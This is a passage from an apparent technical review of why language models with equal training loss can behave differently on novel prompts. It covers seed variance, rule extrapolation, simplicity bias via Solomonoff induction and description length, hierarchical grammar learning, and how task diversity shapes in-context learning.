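Suppose one model has a loss of 2 on an easy passage and 5 on a hard one. If a second model has a loss of 1.9 on the easy passage, the pattern they found implies that its loss on the hard one will be about 4.9. In symbols, for any two pieces of text $d$ and $d'$ and two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

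$$L(\theta, d) - L(\theta, d') \approx L(\theta', d) - L(\theta', d')$$

where $L$ is the loss. Equivalently, one model's loss is the other's plus a constant. For models trained with the optimizers Adam and Muon, the constant was about 0.07 after 10,000 steps, across 20,480 batches of 1,024 tokens each.

The fit was good but not perfect. After 2,000 steps, the agreement score between Adam and each of the other optimizers was above 0.95, where 1 means the losses differ only by a constant. From batch to batch, the gap between two models' losses also varied less than a quarter as much as the losses themselves. Averaging over 1,024 tokens could hide differences on individual tokens, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison one token at a time and reached the same conclusion.

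The pattern also held for models with different initial weights, with several designs of the attention mechanism (the part of the network that combines information from earlier tokens), and with half the original width. It did not hold at a twelfth of the original width. It appeared again at 700 million and 4.5 billion parameters, where the only comparison was between Adam and Muon. Training the models on different kinds of text disrupted the pattern most.

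Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost none of the loss is a fixed property of the text. They trained a network on single pieces of text and could bring its loss down to about 0.001, compared with around 3.5 in normal training. They therefore reject the explanation that some tokens are harder to predict than others for any competent model, as a stranger's surname seems harder than the last word of a famous quotation.

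This conclusion seems premature. A network can learn to give one surname a probability close to 1 if that surname is all it has to predict, but no model can do that for every surname that could have appeared in the same place. Much of the pattern could still arise because the same text is hard for every model to predict, which would mean that the models have all learned roughly the same statistics of web text. That would be a finding about ordinary text, but it would give less reason to expect the models to agree on other kinds of text.

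Two models with equal loss on a token can still make different predictions, because they can spread the remaining probability differently across other tokens. These differences can greatly affect the text they generate from a prompt.

### What random tokens can show

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on text unlike the training data. On a different collection of web text, the losses still differed by a near constant. This pattern was weaker on scientific papers and computer code, though it generally became clearer as training went on. Strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary showed no clear sign of it.

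Random text is a poor test of whether models diverge on strange text, so the last result doesn't prove that they do. In random text, each token is equally likely whatever came before, so the best possible prediction gives all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. A model that did this would have a loss of about 10.8 nats on every token. Two such models would agree perfectly, but a score that compares how their losses rise and fall would be meaningless because their losses would never change.

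Real models do not predict random text that well, so their losses do vary, but averaging over a batch removes most of this variation. The average loss over 1,024 unrelated tokens varies only 1/32 as much as the loss on a single token. Batches of ordinary text differ much more, because some come from formulaic pages and others from difficult ones. Two models could therefore handle random text in fairly similar ways and still get a low agreement score, because small differences between them would be large relative to the remaining variation.

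The lack of a clear pattern still suggests that the models respond to gibberish in partly different ways. If they had all fallen back on the general frequency of tokens, their losses should have risen together on batches that happened to contain more rare tokens. But a prompt like the 2061 report from Lisbon has normal grammar, familiar words and a recognisable format, and only the situation is new. Papers and code are a better guide to such a prompt than random tokens are, and on papers and code the models' agreement weakened but did not disappear.

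### Differences that stay hidden until fine-tuning

The largest spread between seeds in recent work comes from an experiment in an artificial world. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 copies of a small language model on statements about 5,175 cities. A typical statement gave the distance between two cities, each identified only by a code. The models never received the cities' coordinates, so they had to learn some kind of map from the statements.

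The final losses of all 278 runs fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task: given four cities, find the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The test mixed cities from both groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of the runs stayed below 0.205, a level that Yang and Park treat as a failure to generalise.

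The runs' losses fell within a 5% band but were not equal, and runs with lower loss tended to do a little better. But loss accounted for only 17% of the variation. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as you would expect if you picked 27 runs at random. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for runs near the borderline.

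Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations. Training two poor runs to imitate the internal activity of a good one raised their accuracy on the mixed test to about 0.28, while training them to imitate its predictions on the pretraining text left their accuracy at 0.07. The poor runs had already picked the same most likely next token as the good run 81% of the time, and imitating its predictions raised this to 83 or 84%. Predictions on familiar text therefore revealed little about what mattered for the new task.

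Some evidence suggests the same is true of real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned the Pythia runs on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. The public 410-million-parameter runs include the two with loss spikes, so unstable training may explain some of the wider range.

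Nielsen and colleagues proved that models can make similar predictions from very different representations, and this experiment gives a practical example. It does not directly show that the base models would have answered a new prompt differently, because the angle task was not in pretraining and a base model could not have identified the task. But if a new prompt depends on those representations, the seed could matter a lot.

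### Equal perplexity and a lost ability

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found a large difference that appeared without task-specific fine-tuning. They continued pretraining Llama 2, a Meta base model trained mostly on English, using only Basque text for one version and including 20% English for the other.

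For the 13-billion-parameter model, the two versions were almost equally good at predicting Basque. Their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was 2.79 without English and 2.82 with it. Elhady and colleagues then gave them little puzzles with no instructions. A prompt might contain these lines:

> 85, 24, 63: 85
> 29, 47, 79: 79
> 59, 77, 41: 77
> 19, 81, 88:

The model has to work out from the examples that the answer is the largest number. The version trained without English was very slightly better at predicting Basque text, but it got 29.4% of these puzzles right, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with English. On multiple-choice questions in Basque, which also came with worked examples, it scored 35.2%, compared with 42.5%.

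In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt fell almost to zero within the first few steps of Basque-only training and then recovered only partly. The Basque perplexity curve did not show this change. The result is close to a real example of the two models in Reizinger and colleagues' proof about in-context learning.

This result is limited evidence. The versions had different training text, so they don't show that one procedure can return different models by chance, and their losses were equal only on Basque. The effect also nearly vanished in a newer model, Llama 3.1, where the puzzle scores were 42.0% with English and 41.2% without.

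### Which studies tested base models on new prompts?

The language-model studies differ in how close they come to testing a base model on a novel prompt.

| Study | What differed between models | Fine-tuned for a task first? | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed | Yes | Sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Yes, except on StereoSet | Trap sentences; gaps to fill in |
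| van der Wal and colleagues | Pretraining seed | No | Multiple-choice questions |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Pretraining seed | No | Held-out text; pairs of sentences |
| Zhang and colleagues | Optimizer, architecture, initial weights | No | Web text, papers, code, random tokens |
| Yang and Park | Pretraining seed | Yes | Unseen combinations of cities or facts |
| Elhady and colleagues | Training text | No | Puzzles and questions with worked examples |

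Only the random tokens are clearly unlike any training text, and they are also the hardest to interpret. None of these studies gave a set of equally good base models a well-written prompt about an unheard-of situation and compared what they wrote. Based on the results for rare tokens, papers and code, the models would probably differ more on such a prompt than on ordinary news, but those results don't show whether they would differ in wording or in the events they describe.

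## Does training favour the simplest rule that fits?

The training loss does not determine how a model behaves on a new prompt, so any regularity in that behaviour has to come from inductive bias. The usual suggestion is that training favours simple rules. If that were true and precise enough, we could predict how a model would continue the Lisbon report by finding the simplest hypothesis that fits the training text. Decent evidence supports a bias of roughly this kind, but using it to predict a model's answer to a particular prompt is much harder.

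### After a broken rule

The cleanest experiments test rule extrapolation, which means continuing to obey one rule of the training data when the prompt has already broken another. Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) on texts like "aabb", in which a's are followed by the same number of b's. They then tested the models on the 251 eight-letter prompts that cannot begin such a text.

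Over 20 seeds, the networks finished an average of 43.7% of these prompts with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, with individual seeds ranging from 33.9% to 62.9%. Among networks steered with extra rule-breaking examples, those given balanced endings averaged 83% and those given unbalanced endings scored 0%. The held-out losses were 0.0215 for ordinary training, 0.0199 with the balanced endings and 0.0223 with the unbalanced ones.

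How impressive 43.7% is depends on the comparison. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, the score of an untrained network. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros and colleagues instead put it at 15.4%, which a model that gives every token the same probability would score. A model that always stops immediately would score 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four of each letter. The transformers beat this too, but by a smaller margin.

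Mészáros and colleagues compared five architectures on six artificial languages. They tested a transformer, which can access every earlier token; three networks that update a memory as they process the text (the LSTM, its newer variant xLSTM, and Mamba); and a linear model too weak to learn the languages. Each language had two rules, and each test prompt broke one of them. The table shows the percentage of finished texts that obeyed the other rule.

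| Language | Surviving rule | Chance | Transformer | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with *b*, even number of *a*s | Even number of *a*s | 50.0 | 44.5 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 |
| *b*s, then an even number of *a*s | Even number of *a*s | 50.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| *a*s, then as many *b*s | Equal numbers | 15.4 | 65.7 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 |
| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets nest | 12.7 | 98.0 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 |
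| *a*s, then as many *b*s, then as many *c*s | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 18.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Paired brackets that may cross | Square brackets pair up | 12.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 |

The transformer clearly did best on the language of *a*s and *b*s. The linear model stopped at once, which scores 27.5%, and Mamba did barely better at 29.6%. The order reversed on the first two languages, which are *regular*, the simplest class in the standard ranking of formal grammars.

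Mészáros and colleagues used the highest accuracy each run reached during training, which probably helps explain why their transformers scored 66% while Reizinger and colleagues' scored 44%. Mészáros and colleagues also had their networks always output the most probable token. When the networks instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, the LSTM did best overall.

The transformer also did badly on familiar prompts, so its low scores on the regular languages are not really failures of extrapolation. It obeyed the even-number rule on only 39% of familiar prompts in the first language and 16% in the second, yet its test loss was within 0.002 of the LSTM's. The loss probably reflects these mistakes only weakly, because the rule mainly determines where a text may stop, and a mistake there affects few tokens in a long string.

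There are also sensible ways to finish "abaa" other than making the numbers of *a*s and *b*s equal. In an informal pilot, the 14 participants more often avoided putting an *a* after a *b* in the part they added than evened out the letters.

### Weighting hypotheses by their length

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what an ideal predictor should do with such prompts, and they answer by adapting Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. The theory relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A million *a*s have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity because the program has to contain all million letters.

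The ideal predictor works as follows:

1. List every hypothesis that a program could implement, and give each one a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of length halves the weight.
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the training text, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Average the hypotheses' predictions for the prompt, using these weights.

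For a training set $D$ and hypotheses $p_i$, the prediction for the next token $x$ is

$$p(x \mid \text{prompt}, D) = \sum_i w_i(D)\, p_i(x \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad w_i(D) \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D)$$

Suppose there are only three hypotheses about the language of *a*s and *b*s. "Any number of *a*s, then any number of *b*s" takes 40 bits to write down. "Always finish with equal numbers" takes 60 bits. "Finish with equal numbers, but stop at once if an *a* has followed a *b*" takes 63 bits.

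The 40-bit hypothesis starts with about a million times the weight of the 60-bit one. But it wastes probability on texts like "aab", so it gives each real text a lower probability. If that probability is lower by a factor of eight (3 bits), seven texts are enough to cancel its initial advantage.

Each training text has the same probability under both of the other two hypotheses, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial 8 to 1 however much text arrives. If the 60-bit hypothesis continues "abaa" with a *b*, the ideal predictor gives that *b* a probability of about 8/9 and the end of the text about 1/9.

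No computer could run this procedure, since no program can compute $K$ in general. It is a standard to compare real models with.

### Why the starting weights never wash out

Ordinary Solomonoff induction famously ends up with the right predictions whatever its starting weights, provided that the true source is somewhere on the list. The reason is short, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, build on it. Let $\xi$ be the weighted average of all the hypotheses $\nu_i$. Since the average includes the true source $\nu_k$ with weight $w_k$,

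$$\xi(x) \ge w_k\, \nu_k(x)$$

for every text $x$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \nu_k(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_k}$$

The left side is the predictor's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of the true source. If the source has a starting weight of $2^{-60}$, the predictor's total loss is at most 60 bits more than the source's, even if the text has a trillion tokens. With a starting weight of $2^{-6000}$, the limit is 6,000 bits, which is still almost nothing per token in a text that long.

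But this bound only limits errors that add to the loss, and errors on a prompt the source never produces add nothing. Someone who initially gives the 63-bit hypothesis more weight than the 60-bit one will therefore still expect the text to stop after "abaa", even with infinite training data. Mészáros and colleagues accept this and choose the weights $2^{-K}$ so that predictions in such cases favour the simpler explanation.

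This analysis required changes to Solomonoff's original theory. Solomonoff's predictor gives every possible string some probability and treats the training data and the prompt as one long sequence, so nothing counts as outside its distribution. The modified version learns from the training data alone and keeps its weights fixed when the prompt arrives. It also defines each hypothesis by its predictions after every prompt, including prompts to which the hypothesis gives probability zero.

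The theory is compatible with rule extrapolation, but it does not predict the figures in the table. Nobody has calculated which hypothesis about the language of *a*s and *b*s is shortest. Each trained transformer also balanced the letters after some prompts but not others. None of the tidy rules above would do that, so what each transformer learned was messier and could well be longer.

### Which rule do networks learn first?

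Mészáros and colleagues' main evidence for a simplicity bias is the order in which a transformer learned the two rules. They tracked the probability it gave to every eight-letter string, and these probabilities were roughly equal at first. Partway through training, strings that put all *a*s before all *b*s had become more likely than the rest, whether or not they had equal numbers of each. Later, the probability concentrated on strings that obeyed both rules. They argue that the ordering rule is simpler, so the ideal predictor would also learn it first.

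This fits an older finding, which *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions in a review of the subject, that networks learn linear functions first and increasingly complex ones as training continues. But models may also learn the ordering rule first because it reduces the loss more. It removes a wrong option at every step after the first *b*, while the counting rule mostly helps to predict where the text ends. Gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights in whatever direction lowers the loss) would therefore tend to find the ordering rule first even if the two rules were equally simple. Also, Mamba already gave the most probability to correctly ordered strings before any training.

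### Random weights

A better test is to skip training and look at which functions a network computes when its weights are random. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews several studies that did this. Some functions appeared many orders of magnitude more often than others, and the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This is the relationship $2^{-K}$ describes, although the researchers had to use computable substitutes for $K$.

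Training might favour simple rules because more settings of the network's weights compute them. Imagine a network with 100 weights, each either +1 or −1. If a function needs only ten of them to have particular values, the other 90 can be anything, so $2^{90}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible settings compute it, a share of $2^{-10}$. A function that needs 50 particular values has a share of $2^{-50}$. Real networks are more complicated, but Ebtekar and colleagues cite a similar proof that in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the space of weights.

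If simple functions fill most of that space, training may find them just because they are so common. Gradient descent would then matter much less than the architecture. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis, and earlier tests of it gave contradictory results.

Pakman and colleagues studied small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They then compared the typical test accuracy of the settings that classify every training image correctly with the test accuracy that gradient descent achieves.

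With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the typical setting of their basic network classified 28.5% of the test images correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap therefore shrank from about 30 points to 13.5, and it also shrank for the other networks and for pictures of clothing. Both sides seem to have been partly right, since gradient descent matters a great deal when data is scarce and the architecture accounts for more of the result as data increases.

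I think the small-data result is more relevant to novel prompts, since the training text contains nothing about what to do after "abaa". This is only an analogy, though, because Pakman and colleagues measured ordinary generalisation, using test images from the same source as the training images.

The bias towards simple functions also depends on the design of the network. According to Pakman and colleagues' review, it weakens when the weights put a network into a "chaotic" regime, where small changes in the input have large effects. *Sometimes less is more* mentions networks that have special activation functions (the formula each unit applies to its input) and favour complex functions instead.

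### Small weights and flat minima

Training usually includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one kind of network this amounts to preferring short programs. The network is a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and stores each weight with fixed precision $\delta$. For a function $f$ with Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$, the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

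$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $K(f)$ grows. The left side measures the total size of the weights $\theta$. If every nonzero weight has the smallest allowed size, it is simply the number of nonzero weights. Ignoring the fact that the formula is only exact in the limit, a function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 of them.

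This is the closest anyone has come to deriving the ideal predictor's preference from an ordinary training method, but it has two large gaps. The theorem describes the best possible weights, not the ones gradient descent finds. Musat also checked whether drawing weights at random would favour short programs in these networks, and the partial results were negative. As the network grows, either almost no draws have small weights or almost all draws produce networks that never output anything.

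Another idea is that training finds flat minima, regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. Reizinger and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues trained a large transformer that could have copied a small one exactly, but it ended in a flatter region with the same pretraining loss instead. Pakman and colleagues note that flat minima often generalise well, but that researchers still dispute whether flatness is the cause.

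Flatness is related to simplicity, because weights in a flat region can be specified less precisely and so take fewer bits to write down. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, makes this precise using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. The central quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. Roughly, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, so a low $\lambda$ means that a lot of volume remains even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Urdshals proves that the length of a compressed description of the network and its data depends on $\lambda$.

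In principle, this could help with new prompts. Two networks that disagree about "abaa" may have the same loss but different values of $\lambda$, in which case the one with the lower $\lambda$ takes up more of the space. This doesn't establish whether gradient descent ends up there more often.

### Trapping a transformer

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets up almost exactly the choice at issue here, between a simple wrong rule and a complicated right one that fit the data about equally well. The experiment uses functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. It measures their complexity by sensitivity, which is the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually. Sensitivity is 0 for a function that ignores its input and highest for one that outputs whether the number of 1s is odd, because every flip changes that answer.

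The networks had to learn a function from inputs with some bits flipped at random, but the answers came from the original inputs. Peters and colleagues chose the function so that a much less sensitive one would predict the noisy data almost as well. The transformers converged on the less sensitive function. The LSTMs learned neither function, because they mostly memorised the training examples.

The less sensitive function predicted the noisy data slightly better, so the loss could explain why the transformers learned it. To check this, Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised low sensitivity. The transformers then found the true function, but only within a narrow range of settings for the penalty. This suggests that the transformers could learn the true function and that their bias had kept them from learning it.

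### What complexity costs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will switch from one rule to another. They treat training as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data. With $N$ training examples, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{length of the rule} + N \times \text{excess loss per example}$$

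Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and loses 0.3 bits on every example, while the proper rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and loses nothing. After $N$ examples the shortcut's total is $100 + 0.3N$ bits, which is less than the proper rule's 1,000 until $N$ reaches 3,000.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. In one version, the colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In another version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the answer very well but took many examples to learn. Networks used shape at first and later switched to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the correlation between the predicted and actual switching points was 0.976.

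The fit is impressive, but part of it follows from how Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule. They used the extra loss a network accumulates while learning the rule, so a "simple" rule is by definition one that such networks learn quickly. The experiment shows that learning speed predicts which rule a network will use, but not that networks favour short programs in any more general sense.

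The formula also helps explain how limited a role simplicity plays in a large language model. A rule that saves a millionth of a bit per token will save 6 million bits over a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, so it is worth having even if it takes millions of bits to describe. A model trained on that much text should therefore learn a huge number of complicated special cases. But if two rules differ only on prompts outside the support, the difference in excess loss is zero, so no value of $N$ makes the longer rule worthwhile, and simplicity would decide between them.

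### Simple and wrong

A preference among rules that fit equally well can easily lead to a rule that nobody wanted. Examples include the colour shortcut and the word-overlap shortcut that some of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT learned. More training text does not always help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models given only their current subproblem with models given all their previous reasoning. Both can learn the task on familiar problems, but having all the previous reasoning can be a disadvantage on unfamiliar ones, because it can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one.

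Extending these results to large models is also risky. Reizinger and colleagues' training set had only 128 different texts, and Pakman and colleagues' networks had at most about 150,000 weights. There is some evidence from language models. A 2023 study by Goldblum and colleagues, cited by Mészáros and colleagues, found that even untrained language models lean towards sequences of low complexity. But Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, say it remains to be seen whether the bias in random weights extends to all short programs, and what it means for the training methods used in practice.

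The variation between seeds is another reason for caution. If training always found the simplest rule, the seed would hardly matter, yet Reizinger and colleagues' transformers, which differed only in their seed, ranged from 34% to 63%. A weaker bias towards simplicity could explain this. If training picked each rule with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the rule's length in bits, it would pick a rule only twice as often as one that was one bit longer, and different seeds would often lead to different rules.

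### Simple in which language?

The most fundamental problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with *Hamlet*. The words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who has memorised the play, but someone who has never heard of it needs the whole text.

Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. With enough data, this stops mattering for ordinary predictions, but it can matter for "abaa" however much data there is, since a few bits are enough to reverse the order of the 60-bit and 63-bit hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that *any* set of starting weights counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, which is a mathematical form of Goodman's point about "grue".

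Which rules are simple seems to depend on the type of network. A short program with one bit of memory can check whether a text has an even number of *a*s. LSTMs learned this rule well, but transformers often failed even on familiar prompts. Transformers did far better with nested brackets, which need a more complicated program. Some researchers therefore measure a rule's simplicity by the length of its program in a language designed to resemble a transformer.

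Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring the length of a program given all the information the learner already has. A rule is then simple if it needs only a short program beyond that information. This seems right to me for language models, because a model late in training can build on everything it has learned. It also makes a rule's simplicity much harder to judge from outside, because it depends on what the model has already learned.

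Which reading of the Lisbon report is simpler depends on what the model has learned from the rest of its training text. Continuing the report as news looks simpler at first, because that rule needs no exception for dates after the end of the corpus. But a model that has already learned to recognise fiction by its unlikely events could apply the same rule to a state dissolved by its pension fund, with almost no added complexity.

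## How much does the choice depend on what is in the training data?

If a rule's simplicity depends on what a model has already learned, then the rest of the training text should influence how the model handles prompts that the text doesn't cover. Researchers have confirmed this by changing only the training text, which led the same network to follow a different rule on new prompts. The text that made the difference often seems to have little to do with the prompts.

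### Two ways to form a question

The standard test case comes from English grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

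The two rules give different results when a relative clause follows the subject, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

1. The sentence has two auxiliaries. "Doesn't" belongs to the clause about singing, and "does" belongs to the main clause.
2. The linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
3. The hierarchical rule moves "does" and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

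Only the second question is English, but a model can't learn this from the usual training set for the task. Each statement in that set comes with a marker that means either "copy this" or "make this a question", and statements like the one about the singing unicorn appear only with the copy marker. Such a statement followed by the question marker therefore has probability zero in the training distribution, just like "abaa" in the language of *a*s and *b*s.

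Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained several kinds of network on this task, with ten seeds each. Every network got at least 95% of familiar sentences right. On the new kind of statement, Petty and Frank checked only the first word of the question, which is enough to tell the rules apart. The median transformer chose the word given by the hierarchical rule 0.03% of the time, and the seed made almost no difference. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers do well on grammar because their training sets are huge, and that the architecture has no useful bias towards sentence structure.

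Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained for longer and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off. At that point, Murty and colleagues' models still averaged less than 40% on the new questions. With further training, average accuracy reached about 80% on tasks where earlier work had reported less than 20%. Networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule with most seeds, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely did.

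The two experiments differed in training objective as well as training length. Petty and Frank's networks received a loss only for the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues' networks were language models, which receive a loss for every token, including those of the original statement. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives, using the same length of training for each. Only language modelling produced good results on all five grammar tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions, and some seeds reached 100%. An older type of network without attention also learned the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model, but not when the loss covered only the output.

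One of the other objectives was used to train the same kind of transformer but left the statement out of the loss. It averaged 60% at best on English questions, though it matched language modelling on two other tasks in some settings. So predicting the statement seems to help a model learn the rule for questions, even though the statement contains no question.

### Copied sentences that decide the rule

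Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, identified which statements matter. They kept all the question examples and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. In one version, the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the singing unicorn. In another, any clause came at the end, and a third version had no copying.

All the models were perfect on the kinds of questions they were trained on. When the training data had no mid-sentence clauses, none of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied sentence had a mid-sentence clause, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

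A likely reason is that these sentences are hard to predict without tracking their structure. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", each auxiliary comes soon after its noun, so a model can choose between "do" and "does" from the last few words. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second auxiliary follows "sing" but has to agree with "unicorn". A model that has learned to link the auxiliary to "unicorn" when copying the sentence can do the same when forming a question.

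Mixing the two kinds of copied sentence made the outcome much less predictable. Some seeds settled on the hierarchical rule and scored 100% on the new questions, while others settled on the linear rule and scored 0%. Others never settled, and their scores swung between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) only 2,000 steps apart. The training loss and the accuracy on familiar questions were stable and similar for every seed, so two checkpoints of one run could have nearly the same loss but form new questions differently.

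Ahuja and colleagues found something similar inside the networks. They took a partly trained model that scored 30% on the new questions and switched off some of its attention heads (the units that make up the attention mechanism). One selection of heads left a smaller network that followed the hierarchical rule and scored 100%. Another left one that followed the linear rule and scored 0%, though it was still perfect on familiar questions. The same method failed on untrained networks, so the selection process had not simply created the two rules. They could still find both smaller networks late in training, but when the training data included examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could not find one that followed the linear rule.

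These are small models trained on artificial sentences. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report comparable swings in language model pretraining. On simple tests, models often switched suddenly between matching surface patterns and applying a more general method, while their loss looked stable. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints did not remove the swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which ones dominate.

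### Few tasks or many

The variety of the training data matters as well as its content. Qin and colleagues varied the number of grammatical structures among the 50,000 copied sentences, all of which had a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had trained on but not to new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule for all sentences.

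The most precise results on variety come from a numerical task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts containing up to 16 input-answer examples. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the answer was a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The model had to work out the weights from the examples. Each set of weights counts as one task, and training used a fixed number of tasks, $M$, with fresh inputs every time.

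There are two natural methods for this. A memorising method assumes that the prompt must come from one of the $M$ training tasks. It averages their weights $w^{(i)}$, giving each task a share $p_i$ that depends on how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The general method is ridge regression, which allows any weights that fit the examples, with a mild penalty on large ones.

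Suppose each input is a single number and the only training tasks are "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5". A prompt then contains the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by the input 3. The squared errors on the examples total 5 for "multiply by 2" and 20 for "multiply by 5". With Raventós and colleagues' noise variance of 0.25, the memorising method gives the first task about ten trillion times as much weight as the second, so it predicts 6. Ridge regression estimates a multiplier of 2.86 and predicts 8.6, much closer to the 9 that most people would give.

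Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising method, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks for longer on the same tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the networks moved back towards memorising. Above it, they moved even closer to ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

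The result above the threshold is surprising because the networks learned the general method even though the memorising method has the lowest possible training loss for any finite list of tasks. In the "abaa" example, by contrast, both rules have the same training loss. The networks also beat a memorising method with the best possible amount of blur, so they had not merely stored a blurred version of the list.

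The threshold depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the data. Weight decay lowered it, and making a small network deeper or wider raised it, so two networks trained on the same tasks could use different methods. It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide a corpus into tasks and count them.

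### Does the general method last?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these results with the same kind of trade-off between loss and complexity that Marty and colleagues used to predict when a network would switch rules. They describe a network's behaviour as a weighted mixture of the memorising method and the general one. The log odds in favour of memorising are

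$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - C$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising method's loss is, and $C$ is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly the network learns from data. The list of tasks makes the memorising method complex, so $C$ grows with the number of tasks.

With little training, the penalty dominates and the network uses the general method. It switches to memorising when

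$$N = \left(\frac{C}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

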